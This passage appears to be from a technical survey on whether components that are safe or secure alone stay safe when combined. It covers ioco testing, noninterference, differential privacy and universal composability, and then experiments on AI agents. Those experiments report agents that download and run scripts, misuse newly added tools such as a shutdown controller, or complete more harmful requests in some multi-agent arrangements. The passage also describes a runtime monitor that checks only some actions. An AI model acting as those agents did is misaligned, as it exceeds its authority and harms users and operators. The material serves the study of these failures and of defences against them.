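Daca and colleagues instead calculate which input sequences need only unit testing. Their drinks machine has a user interface that accepts orders for tea or coffee, and a drink maker whose specification has no step for a tea order. A drink maker that makes coffee when it receives a tea order therefore conforms to its specification. Their algorithm looks for states of the joined specification in which one component can send a message that the other's specification does not cover. Working backwards, it removes every state from which the system's own outputs could lead to such a message, whatever the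 user does next. If the components conform to their specifications, the assembled system conforms on all the remaining input sequences, so these need no integration tests.

For the drinks machine, the calculation excludes orders for tea. It also excludes requests for milk if the internal messages are hidden, because a customer can add milk only until the user interface forwards the order to the drink maker, and nobody outside the machine can see when that happens. The developer can then disable the tea and milk buttons, make the internal message visible, revise the specifications, or run integration tests on only the excluded sequences.

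The method can also leave no joined specification. This happened when Daca and colleagues applied it to specifications from a public collection for a protocol that resends data when no acknowledgement arrives in time. No user behaviour could rule out an acknowledgement arriving just as the sender was about to resend, a case the sender's specification did not cover. After the researchers revised the sender and receiver specifications by hand, the joined specification had 12 states and 24 steps, and components that conformed to the revised specifications needed no integration tests.

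*Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* uses a similar condition, called *mutual acceptance*. Each specification must cover every message the other component can send at that point, but can omit inputs that never arrive. Developers can check this from the specifications alone, so they can find the gap in the parking example before anyone builds a controller. *Testing Compositionality* (van Cuyck, Tretmans and van Arragon, 2024) gives an algorithm for the check.

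A tester can also look for the gaps while testing. In *Compositional ioco using model-based mocking*, Booy, Keiren and van der Bijl (2023) tested one service of a web shop and replaced its neighbours with stand-ins generated from the neighbours' specifications. If the service sent a message that a stand-in's specification did not cover, the test failed, meaning that either the specification was incomplete or the service had a bug. The researchers put 20 bugs into the service, one at a time. The new method found 19, as did two methods that ran all the real services together, and the remaining bug probably could never take effect. For 6 of the 19, testing with stand-ins was significantly faster than the testing tool's usual way of testing everything together, and it was never significantly slower.

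This is good evidence that specifications can replace real neighbours in tests, but weak evidence about interaction faults. All 20 bugs were in the service under test, and 19 of them could be found without its neighbours.

### Combining samples approximately

Ioco theory requires a component to conform in every case. Hamlet, a software-testing researcher, proposed a less demanding alternative that treats test results as samples and combines them into an approximate prediction for the whole system.

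In this method, the tester divides each component's possible inputs into *subdomains*, such as ranges of numbers. The tester then runs the component on inputs from each subdomain and records in a table the average output and any other property of interest, such as the running time or failure rate. To predict what component $A$ followed by component $B$ will do on one of $A$'s subdomains, a system's designer looks up $A$'s average output there, finds the subdomain of $B$ that contains it, and reads what the tester recorded for $B$. The predicted running time, for instance, is the sum of the two recorded times. The designer needs only the tables, and so can compare combinations of components without running or even having them.

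The outputs that $A$ produced in its tests are almost never the values that the tester tried on $B$, so the two sets of results can't be combined directly. Subdomains connect them by treating all the inputs in one range as alike.

The error comes from that assumption. According to *Component-Based Software Development*, a chapter of case studies on building systems from components, the designers' choice of subdomains heavily affects the accuracy of the calculations. If there are only a few subdomains, each average may cover very different values, and the predictions can be inaccurate. If each component has only one, the method just combines single numbers that do not represent the components.

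A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose $A$ accepts numbers from 0 to 100, and outputs 0 if the number is below 50 and 100 otherwise. Suppose also that $B$ fails on inputs below 10 or above 90 and works on the rest, and that its tester has divided its inputs into subdomains at those points. If $A$ has a single subdomain, its average output is about 50, a value it never produces. $B$ works on 50, so the calculation predicts that the system always works, but it always fails. Splitting $A$'s inputs at 50 gives average outputs of 0 and 100, which makes the prediction exactly right.

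So separate samples can predict a failure of the whole if the subdomain boundaries are in the right places. But to check this, the tester needs to know where each component's behaviour changes. The method is better suited to running times and failure rates than to security, because a vulnerability may depend on a few unusual inputs that have almost no effect on an average but that an attacker can deliberately send.

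### What the guarantee depends on

The ioco theorem requires every component to conform, which a finite set of tests usually cannot establish. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (Noroozi, Mousavi and Willemse, 2013) explains that an algorithm exists that generates only fair tests, which no conforming component can fail. For any component that does not conform, some test could detect the fault. But a specification with even one loop has infinitely many traces. The coffee machine, for example, can accept coins forever, so a tester who stops after a million coins has only sampled its behaviour. If a component can choose between outputs, it may also have happened to make the allowed choice each time it was tested.

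The theorem implies that if the whole has a fault, there is a fault that some isolated test could find, but it gives no quick way to find that test.

*Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* also requires that the components communicate as their specifications describe and that no hidden environment influences them. Suppose two programs each save their working data in a temporary file, and both use the same file name. Each passes every test when run alone, but when they run together, one overwrites the other's data and causes the other to produce wrong results. The theorem does not apply here because the programs influence each other through the file, which is in neither specification.

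The theory also assumes a manageable set of possible messages. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* says that its theory covers only messages with fixed labels, whereas real systems usually send data, and that it would need to be extended before practical use. Industrial tools such as the one in the web-shop experiment can generate tests with data, but that does not by itself extend the proof to messages that carry data.

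### A system can conform and still do harm

Even if all these premises hold, the theorem guarantees only conformance to the joined specification. In the Bob example, a natural specification for the agent's prompt and model together is that group members may use the accounts on the list. A natural specification for the memory is that it returns whatever list someone stored. After both updates, each component conforms, and so does the whole. The joined specification allows Bob to use the BoA account, so his access cannot fail a test against that specification.

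The two valve controllers with a hidden shared bit raise the same problem in another form. A specification that covers one controller can only allow it to open or close its valve. Joining two such specifications allows every combination, including both valves open, so the safe and unsafe designs both conform. Ioco compares possible outputs, and only a specification that covers both controllers can require their choices to differ.

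Noroozi and colleagues instead start with a specification for the whole system and a description of the platform on which a new component will run, and derive a specification for that component. If the derivation succeeds, any component that conforms to the derived specification will, when combined with the platform, form a system that conforms to the original specification. They call a system specification *decomposable* if such a derivation is possible, and give sufficient conditions for it.

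This includes the requirement for the whole in the test of the part, but the derived specification is valid only for the platform used to derive it. While Bob is outside the group, the memory's specification can allow the BoA account on the list. Once a prompt update adds Bob to the group, the specification must forbid that account, so whoever changes the prompt would have to derive the specification again and retest the memory.

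Developers can also compare the joined specification with the requirements before any tests, which is the task of formal analysis with contracts.

### Language models strain every premise

A specification can easily cover every input to a component that accepts two kinds of coin. For a component that accepts free text, it would have to state what the component may output after every possible paragraph. A developer can meet this condition trivially by allowing any output for any input, but this is demonic completion applied to the whole component, and the specification then excludes nothing. A more useful specification might require that a summary contain no instructions to its reader. That covers every input, but testers then need a reliable way to judge whether a summary contains an instruction, and the next model may treat something as an instruction that the judge did not.

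Free text also makes it hard to check whether two specifications fit together. In the coffee machine, one can list the messages that the drink component sends and see that the money component has no step for the error signal. Two language models whose specifications accept "any English text" satisfy mutual acceptance, but that label does not record what the words mean. One model may use "cleared" to mean that a manager approved a payment, while the other takes it to mean that the bank completed it.

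Subdomains do not solve this for text. Numbers from 10 to 20 form a natural range, and components often treat neighbouring numbers alike, but texts have no such order, and adding the word "not" can reverse the right response. A set of paragraphs also has no average to look up in the next component's table. A tester could sort texts by topic and estimate how often each kind of input leads to each kind of output, but would still have to assume that all texts on one topic have similar effects.

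Random outputs cause a different problem. A language model usually chooses each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, which may make a very large number of continuations possible. Ioco depends only on whether an output is possible, so a component with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a forbidden output does not conform, just as if it produced that output every time. Most language models would therefore fail any specification strict enough to be useful. Testers would also struggle to demonstrate the failure, because random sampling easily misses rare outputs.

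A probabilistic guarantee is more realistic. Suppose that three components each break their specification on at most 1 run in 1,000, whatever inputs they receive, and that the theorem's other premises hold. The whole then breaks the joined specification on at most 3 runs in 1,000, because each time it does, at least one component must have broken its own specification. The limit of 1 in 1,000 must hold for any inputs, so a failure rate measured on a sample of ordinary prompts is not enough.

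Unmodelled channels are common in agents too. Several agents may write to the same files or memory store, and a model may respond to details of a message that the specification leaves out, such as formatting.

The theorem is still useful where a developer can confine the model. Suppose a small conventional program checks every payment before it goes out, and the model has no other way to pay. The model's specification can then allow any text. If the checking program's specification covers every request and allows payments only to a fixed list of accounts, the joined specification excludes all other payments, and the developer only has to show that the checking program conforms to its specification. This would not have kept Bob out if the program had read its list from the agent's memory, because the memory update would have changed the list too. The program would need its own record of who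 may use which account, one that the agent's updates cannot alter.

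## Theory: secrecy requirements that fail when secure parts are joined

The ioco theorem does not help with secrecy requirements. Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0 or 1, regardless of the secret bit it has read. If both outputs are always possible, someone who sees only the output can't rule out either value of the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit conforms to this specification, because it outputs only 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret.

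Security researchers use a different kind of requirement for secrecy, called *noninterference*, under which secret inputs must make no difference to what an unauthorised observer can see. They call secret inputs and outputs *high*, and those the observer can see *low*. Goguen and Meseguer's original 1982 version covers deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. In this version, deleting all the high inputs from any sequence of inputs must leave the low outputs unchanged.

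### Why no single run shows a leak

A tester can check most safety requirements one run at a time. If a specification forbids opening two valves together, a single run with both valves open proves a violation. Testing for noninterference requires comparing runs. A deterministic system leaks if two runs with the same low inputs but different high inputs produce different low outputs.

Two runs are not enough if the system makes random choices, because the outputs may differ by chance. The usual extension to such systems requires that whatever the observer sees could also have happened with other high inputs. A system violates this requirement if one of the required runs is impossible, and no finite number of tests can prove that, since the missing run might appear in the next test.

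McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows that secrecy, unlike an ordinary requirement, can't be checked one run at a time. A system that can produce any behaviour is secure in this sense because the observer can't infer anything from what it does. If an engineer removes every run except those in which each high input reappears as a low output, the system leaks every high input, even though each remaining run was possible in the secure system. So no list of permitted runs can define secrecy, and general theorems about composing requirements on single runs do not apply to it.

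### Two systems that leak once connected

In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a noninterference condition and still leak when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, 1996) gives an example of this for *deducibility security*, which requires that everything the observer might see is compatible with every possible sequence of high inputs.

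System $A$ sends and receives high messages until it sends the low message "stop", which it can do at any time. It then publicly outputs whether the total number of high messages it has sent and received is odd or even. System $B$ does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

$A$ and $B$ are each secure alone because any number of high inputs is compatible with either announcement. For example, if the observer sees $A$ announce "even", $A$ may have received no high messages and sent none, or received one and sent one, for a total of two.

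Now connect them, so that $A$'s high messages and its stop message go to $B$, and $B$'s high messages go to $A$. High messages can still arrive from outside as well. Here are two possible runs:

| Run | Event | A's count | B's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outside message | A sends B a high message | 1 | 1 |
| | A sends "stop" | 1 | 1 |
| | Announcements | odd | odd |
| One outside message | A receives a high message from outside | 1 | 0 |
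| | A sends B a high message | 2 | 1 |
| | A sends "stop" | 2 | 1 |
| | Announcements | even | odd |

A message between $A$ and $B$ adds one to both counts, while a message from outside adds one to only one of them. If the announcements differ, the observer knows that an odd number of high messages, and so at least one, came from outside. Before the connection, $A$ could conceal an incoming message by sending another. It can still send one, but $B$ now counts that message too.

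Someone who knows the complete behaviour of $A$ and $B$ can work out this leak without connecting them, as the table shows. The separate records of $A$ and $B$ contain the necessary information, unlike those of the two valve controllers, but the verdict "deducibility secure" leaves it out.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, addresses this failure with a stricter requirement on each part, called *restrictiveness*. If every part satisfies it, the system formed by connecting them does too.

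The requirement is that a high input must not change any fact about a system's past that affects its future low behaviour. So a high input followed immediately by a low input must have the same visible effect as the low input alone. $B$ fails this test. If it has exchanged no high messages when "stop" arrives, it announces "even", but if a high message arrives immediately before "stop", it announces "odd". Deducibility security does not detect this failure because in some other run $B$ sends another high message before "stop" arrives. $A$ passes because it controls when it stops and can always send another high message first. An analyst can therefore find the fault in $B$ without having $A$.

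For the exact definition, write $\sigma_1 \approx \sigma_2$ if two states of a system differ only in high information, and use the same sign for two sequences of events with the same low events in the same order. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

1. It can accept any input in any state.
2. If $\sigma_1 \approx \sigma_2$, equivalent sequences of inputs can take them to equivalent states.
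3. If $\sigma_1 \approx \sigma_2$ and $\sigma_1$ can produce some sequence of outputs, then $\sigma_2$ can produce an equivalent sequence and end in an equivalent state.

Brackin and colleagues sketch why this still holds when $A$ and $B$ are connected. If $A$ produces an output in one of two equivalent states of the connected system, then by the third condition it can produce an equivalent sequence of outputs in the other. Some of these outputs are inputs to $B$. Their high messages may differ between the two cases, but by the second condition $B$ still ends up in equivalent states. The connected system therefore does too, and the same argument works with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

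Brackin and colleagues also point out that some programs need no inspection. A program that receives information only at or below its own security level, and sends information only at or above that level, is restrictive even if an attacker wrote it. Some information-flow controls for AI agents rely on the same idea.

### Feedback between the parts

McLean distinguishes three ways to join systems. They can run side by side without contact, one can send its outputs to the other (a *cascade*), or each can send outputs to the other (*feedback*). The leak in the example of $A$ and $B$ depends on feedback. If $B$'s high messages went somewhere other than $A$, $B$ could change its own count without changing $A$'s, and any pair of announcements would be possible again.

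McLean traces another of McCullough's examples to feedback and calculates how much it leaks. In the example, two components pass on high messages. If a cancel command arrives when a component has no high message waiting, the component publicly reports "nothing to cancel" half the time. If each component is so fast that it never has a message waiting when run alone, it makes this report half the time whatever the high user does, so it leaks nothing, even to an observer who collects statistics.

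When the components are connected in a loop, however, they pass a high message back and forth forever. McLean assumes that transfers take no time, so one component is always holding the message. Both components report "nothing to cancel" 25% of the time if there is no high message in the loop, but they never both do if there is one. A malicious program with access to secrets can use this difference to send signals to a low user. McLean puts the capacity at about 0.17 bits per signal, though the stated probabilities give 0.16. At that rate, a thousand signals could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

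Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved under composition when there is no feedback. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) gives a sharper result for *generalised noninterference*, a condition that lets the system adjust its high outputs when the high inputs change. If every component satisfies this condition, feedback between two components is the only connection that can make the whole system violate it.

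Zakinthinos and Lee also found that a delay in the high part of the loop can restore security, according to the review of earlier work in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014). In the case of $A$ and $B$, this is because a high message from $A$ can still be on its way when $B$ receives "stop", so that only $A$ has counted it. The announcements can then differ without any message from outside.

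Even without feedback, some secrecy conditions can fail when components are joined. A weaker condition, *generalised noninference*, requires only that whatever the observer sees could also have happened with no high inputs. It can fail in a cascade, although McLean lists it among the conditions that survive one. For example, an upstream component sends a high 1 if it has received a high input and a high 0 if it has not. A downstream component publicly reports whichever digit arrives, and picks 0 or 1 at random if none does. Each satisfies the condition alone, because the upstream component shows the observer nothing and the downstream one could have made either report without any high input. Once they are connected, a report of 1 reveals that the upstream component received a high input.

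### The condition that practical tools enforce

Several tools that track secret information in programs, including Jif, JSFlow and the SPARK Examiner, enforce a condition called *progress-insensitive noninterference*. It allows secrets to affect whether a program ever produces its next low (public) output, but not what that output is. This makes loops easier to handle, because a tool does not have to work out whether a loop that depends on a secret will end.

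Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that two programs can satisfy the condition separately and violate it together. One program reads a secret number and outputs 0 if it is even, and nothing if it is odd. This satisfies the condition because 0 and silence do not count as conflicting outputs. The other program reads no secrets and outputs 1. When both run in parallel under a *fair* scheduler, which eventually gives every program a turn, the observer may see 0 and then 1 if the secret is even, but sees only 1 if it is odd. These outputs conflict, so the combination violates the condition.

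An unfair scheduler might never run the other program, and the resulting lack of output would not conflict with anything. So parallel composition preserves the tools' condition only if the scheduler may leave a program waiting forever, which few users would want.

The program that reads the secret already leaks on its own, because an observer who waits long enough can guess that no 0 is coming. The condition allows this leak, but the program fails a stricter condition, *progress-sensitive noninterference*, which forbids it. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that programs that each meet the stricter condition also meet it when run in parallel, whether or not the scheduler is fair. The condition can still fail if a program's outputs return to it immediately as inputs, but adding a buffer to that loop fixes the problem.

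A similar problem can occur when one process starts after another has finished. *Conservation of CSP Noninterference Security under Sequential Composition* formally proves that noninterference still holds in this case if secrets never affect whether the first process finishes successfully and finishing is never an alternative to another event. Counterexamples show that the theorem is false if either condition is dropped.

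### Privacy losses that add up

Two definitions of privacy for published data behave very differently when someone combines releases. Samarati and Sweeney proposed *k-anonymity* in the late 1990s. A release is k-anonymous if everyone in it has the same identifying details, such as age and district, as at least $k - 1$ others. Suppose a hospital publishes its four patients' diagnoses twice, once with their ages and once with their districts.

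| Diagnosis | Age (in one release) | District (in the other) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 34 | North |
| Asthma | 34 | South |
| Migraine | 51 | North |
| Influenza | 51 | South |

Every age and every district appears twice, so each release is 2-anonymous. But a neighbour who knows that Alice is a 34-year-old patient living in the North can compare the releases and find that only diabetes fits. The same comparison identifies the other three patients.

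*Differential privacy*, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can change the probabilities of the published results. A randomised method $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

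Suppose that two releases each have a loss of at most 0.5 and use independent random noise. One person's record can then change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, in each release. The probability of a pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities, so it can change by a factor of at most

$$e^{0.5} \times e^{0.5} = e^{1.0} \approx 2.72.$$

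The combined loss is at most $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$. This holds even if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first. Two releases that each meet a limit of 0.5 may together exceed it, but anyone who has kept the two numbers can calculate a safe bound for the pair. With k-anonymity, the two values of $k$ are not enough to calculate such a bound.

Even here, the noise added to each release must be independent. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with diabetes and the same count excluding Bob, and adds the same random number to both. Each release can meet the limit of 0.5 by itself, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals whether Bob has diabetes. The shared random number causes the same kind of failure as the hidden bit shared by the valve controllers.

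### Security in every environment

Some cryptographic protocols are similarly secure only when nothing else is running. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, bidders can use *commitments*, the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes. A commitment hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. But with some commitment schemes, a rival can copy a commitment without learning the bid, wait for the original bidder to open it, and then copy the opening too, which submits the same bid. A security definition that covers only one commitment at a time doesn't rule this out.

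Canetti's *universal composability* framework, from 2001, includes the rest of the world in its definition of security as an "environment" that chooses the protocol's inputs, sees its outputs and can talk to the attacker throughout. The definition compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which an imaginary trusted party does the job, for example by holding the bids until the auction closes. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the ideal version makes the two indistinguishable to every environment with realistic computing power. A protocol that allows the copying attack fails this test because the ideal version has no envelope to copy.

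Secure composition follows almost directly from this definition. Suppose a designer replaces the trusted party inside a larger system with the real protocol, and someone could tell the difference. That person and the rest of the system would together form an environment that can distinguish the protocol from the trusted party, which the definition rules out. The basic theorem also assumes that the protocol shares no secret state, such as a key, with the rest of the system.

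### What a composable requirement costs

Whether secure parts form a secure whole thus depends on which requirement "secure" refers to. Of deducibility security and restrictiveness, only checking for restrictiveness reveals the problem with $B$ before anyone connects it. If developers choose a requirement that still holds when parts are joined, verifying each part in isolation can be enough. For secrecy, this usually requires a proof about the component's design or code, since a finite set of runs can't establish that the requirement holds.

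However, the requirement may reject harmless parts. Restrictiveness rejects $B$ even in systems where $B$'s high messages never return to $A$ and nothing leaks. *Separability*, another condition preserved under composition, requires any low behaviour to be compatible with any high behaviour, outputs included. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) shows that it rejects a system that copies low events to a high archive. The archive reveals nothing to low users, but the system fails because the archive's contents depend on what those users did.

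A stricter security requirement can also make a task impossible without extra setup. Two parties can make commitments that are secure when run alone just by exchanging messages, but Canetti and Fischlin proved in 2001 that universally composable commitments also need something such as a random string that both parties trust.

Researchers have reduced some of these drawbacks. Zakinthinos and Lee define a condition that the archive satisfies and that still holds when systems are combined. If one considers only which runs are possible, it is the weakest condition that stops all flow from high to low. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) takes an existing condition that protects only high inputs and removes requirements that its composition proof does not need. More systems satisfy the resulting condition, and it still survives composition, although an earlier paper had described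 the original condition as the weakest of its kind.

A strict requirement is most useful when nobody knows what a component will run alongside. A developer who knows that $B$ will never send messages back to $A$ can accept $B$ under a weaker condition, but has to recheck the connections whenever they change.

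## Experiments in which ordinary components fail only together

The theorems show that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but theorists devised most of the examples to demonstrate this. Experiments can test whether it also happens with components built for other purposes. The experimenter needs a *relation-removal comparison*, which runs the same components with and without the connection between them and keeps everything else the same. Without this comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether a failure would have happened even if the components had not been connected.

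*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a result can be without this comparison. The researchers looked for pairs of agent skills that each passed inspection alone but together gave an agent everything it needed to download, save and run a program. They tested 13 such pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and asked it to download and run a script. The model issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the script in 36 of them.

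Although this evidence suggests the pairs are dangerous, they did not cause the compliance in a control test of six models from other companies. Wang and colleagues gave the models a fixed request of this kind and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. The control did not include Haiku, where the pairs may still have mattered.

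*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four roles that interaction can play in a failure. An *inherited* failure stays much the same when the connection is removed, as in Wang and colleagues' control. An *interaction-amplified* failure can happen without the connection, but interaction makes it more likely or more harmful. A *composition-induced* failure appears only when the parts are combined, and this category includes interaction-only vulnerabilities. A *structurally multi-agent* failure, such as collusion, is a relation among agents, so it can't be defined for one agent alone. Removing the connection doesn't help an experimenter study collusion, because it also removes that relation. The experimenter has to keep the agents connected and vary the connection, for example by blocking one of several channels.

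Few evaluations include these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied failures a single agent might also show, and only 6 of those ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six, including some of the same works, studied failures with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of those included a comparison that varied the relation between agents. The others may well have found real attacks, but they don't show that interaction was responsible.

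### Harmless updates that fail in combination

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Bob example, ran such a comparison on updates to an agent harness. They used published methods that let an agent revise its own memory, prompts, skills and tools based on experience. Nobody wrote an update to cause harm, and no attacker planted text in the tasks. The agent used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, throughout.

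For each request and pair of updates, they ran the agent in four configurations: with the original harness, with each update alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and let the agent finish the task. A kept case counted as a failure if the agent violated the benchmark's safety criterion with both updates installed and the record of its tool calls and their effects indicated that the combination was responsible. They applied the same rule to triples of updates.

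| Benchmark | Pair cases run | Kept | Failures | Triples kept | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Zhang and colleagues chose the cases before looking at any joint results, so they did not select pairs for failing. Their evidence indicates that updates can pass separately and fail together even when no one acts maliciously.

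The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them as one. All the AgentDojo cases came from 60 versions of a single banking request, to calculate a refund. The pool of updates contained one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. Every pair combined the tool update with one of the others, and every triple included both the tool update and the memory update. All 22 failures therefore involved the same tool, and they may be a few interactions observed repeatedly.

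On Agent-SafetyBench, 2 of 11 cases failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%, even if the cases were independent. The filter had also removed 171 of the 182 cases, so the remaining 11 are an unusual group.

The Agent Security Bench cases are more varied, covering 47 tasks and ten agents in fields such as finance, medicine and system administration. The tool update gave each agent one new tool that could have serious consequences, such as a system shutdown controller, and the researchers dropped tasks whose wording might authorise its use. The tools came from the benchmark's records of attacks, but neither the agent nor the method that wrote the updates was given the attackers' instructions. Zhang and colleagues also screened the updates before pairing them with new tasks, and rejected 61 of 235 packages. This screening helps explain why so many cases qualified, and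 the 1.5% applies only to updates that passed it.

### One safe run is weak evidence

Because the model's responses are partly random, an update that behaved safely once may not do so again, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Suppose that two updates don't interact at all, and that the agent commits a violation with probability $p$ in every configuration. The probability that the joint run fails, given that the other three were safe, is

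$$\frac{(1-p)^3 \, p}{(1-p)^3} = p.$$

So if the agent went wrong at random in 5% of all runs, about 5% of the kept cases would look like interaction failures. The filter reduces this effect if some cases are riskier than others, because it is more likely to remove the risky ones, but it doesn't eliminate the effect. A background rate of only 1.5% could produce the whole result on Agent Security Bench, but AgentDojo's 14% is harder to explain this way.

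Agents' results can vary between runs of the same task. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, one agent attempted 32 test points five times each and had mixed results on 16. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 runs, reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Those studies measured task success, but safety results also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found some failures in every model when the same prompt was repeated under fixed settings. None of these studies gives the background rate for Qwen3-32B on a refund request, which may be much lower, but they suggest that a single safe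 run is weak evidence that an update is safe.

Zhang and colleagues inspected the run records, which answers part of the objection. If a violation consisted of using the new tool, it could not have happened under the original harness or with the prompt update alone, because the tool wasn't there. But the agent might still have misused the tool occasionally without the prompt update, and happened not to in the one run that counted. Repeating the tool-only configuration on the failing cases would help settle this. Twenty safe runs in a row would put a 95% upper limit of about 14% on its failure rate, and a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%. The joint configuration would also need repeating, to see whether it fails more often than that.

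It is also unclear how far results from one mid-sized model apply to others. A better model might not use an unnecessary tool. But in the Bob example the agent does what its rule allows, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would open the account at least as often. The totals include both failures of judgement and failures caused by following instructions, without distinguishing them.

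The results also do not show that a richer isolated test would have missed the failures. For example, Zhang and colleagues did not try a prompt update with a range of stand-in tools, and a stand-in that resembled the new tool might have revealed the violation.

In *CoSA* (2026), agents committed violations on 41 of 60 requests (68%) when given selected combinations of skills, and on 5 of 60 when given only one skill from the combination. They completed 55 tasks in each condition. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers selected the combinations, so 68% is not a typical rate. The control also didn't test every skill alone, so the untested skills might have caused some of the violations by themselves.

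*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares five models with and without harmless skills on matched requests, including requests for fraud and disinformation. Of 151 runs that were safe without the skills, 50 became unsafe with them, although in 24 of those 50 the agent did not complete the harmful objective. Some of the 50 reversals were probably due to chance, since a safe run can turn out unsafe when repeated without any skills. The number of unsafe runs that became safe with the skills would help to estimate how many.

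### Checking combinations when they become active

Testing every combination of updates quickly comes to require a large number of tests. With ten versions each of the memory, the prompts and the tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples, and one new version of any component adds another 120 combinations. Two updates may also be in the same harness for a long time before any task uses both.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks combinations while the agent is running. It keeps a list of sets of two or more component versions that have interacted or might interact. After an update, the method looks at earlier interactions close to whatever changed, proposes new sets on the same pattern, and uses a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to discard the implausible ones. During a task, the monitor tracks which versions are influencing the current decision. When every member of a listed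 set is active, it checks the agent's planned action and blocks it if unsafe.

| Method | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 22 failures | 2 failures | 19 failures |
| Check every action | 1 failure, 104 s | 0 failures, 140 s | 0 failures, 81 s |
| Check active listed sets | 2 failures, 33 s | 0 failures, 28 s | 1 failure, 20 s |

Times are the seconds each method added per task. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and stopped almost as many failures as checking every action did. Widening the search for related interactions did not remove the two remaining AgentDojo failures, but it raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that re-evaluates the whole harness after each update. It left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures and 5 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench, which fits their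 point that a dangerous combination may not become active during validation.

These results are good evidence that the monitor can use the list to decide when to check. They are weaker evidence that the monitor would recognise a violation in practice, because it used the same safety criterion that the researchers used to score the runs. In deployment, someone would have to write that criterion first. The loss in usefulness is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give no comparable task completion rate without monitoring. With the monitor, the agent completed its task in 59% of the kept AgentDojo cases, about the same as when every action was checked.

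### Dividing one agent's work among several

Splitting the same job among several agents can also change how a system behaves. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements, mainly using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A malicious user gave ordinary agents harmful requests from existing benchmarks: 100 for using a web browser, 160 for writing code and 44 for operating a desktop computer.

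In some arrangements, an *orchestrator* plans the work and sends instructions to other agents, which may be specialists with different tools. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents message each other directly and all see the whole task. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in each environment.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
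| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The overall effect is amplification, since the single agent already completed some harmful tasks. But on the browser, the team with two specialists completed 38 harmful tasks and the single agent completed 10, so at least 28 were completed only by the team. Tests of ordinary competence would not have revealed this difference, because the two completed 40 and 39 of the 42 harmless browser tasks.

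No arrangement was safest in every environment. The mesh was safer than a single agent on the browser but less safe on code. All 12 multi-agent arrangements completed more harmful tasks than the single agent on code, and 7 of the 12 did on the browser. In a mesh, letting agents see each other's reasoning and actions reduced completed harmful tasks from 20.6% to 15.0% on code but increased them from 13.6% to 18.2% on the desktop.

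Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance or scoring errors. On the desktop, for instance, 4.5% and 9.1% are two and four tasks out of 44. Language models judged the outcomes, and when the researchers checked a tenth of the logs they had not already reviewed, they disagreed with 7% of the scores. They corrected those scores, but similar errors probably remain in the logs they didn't check. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a rise from 10 to 38 tasks in 100.

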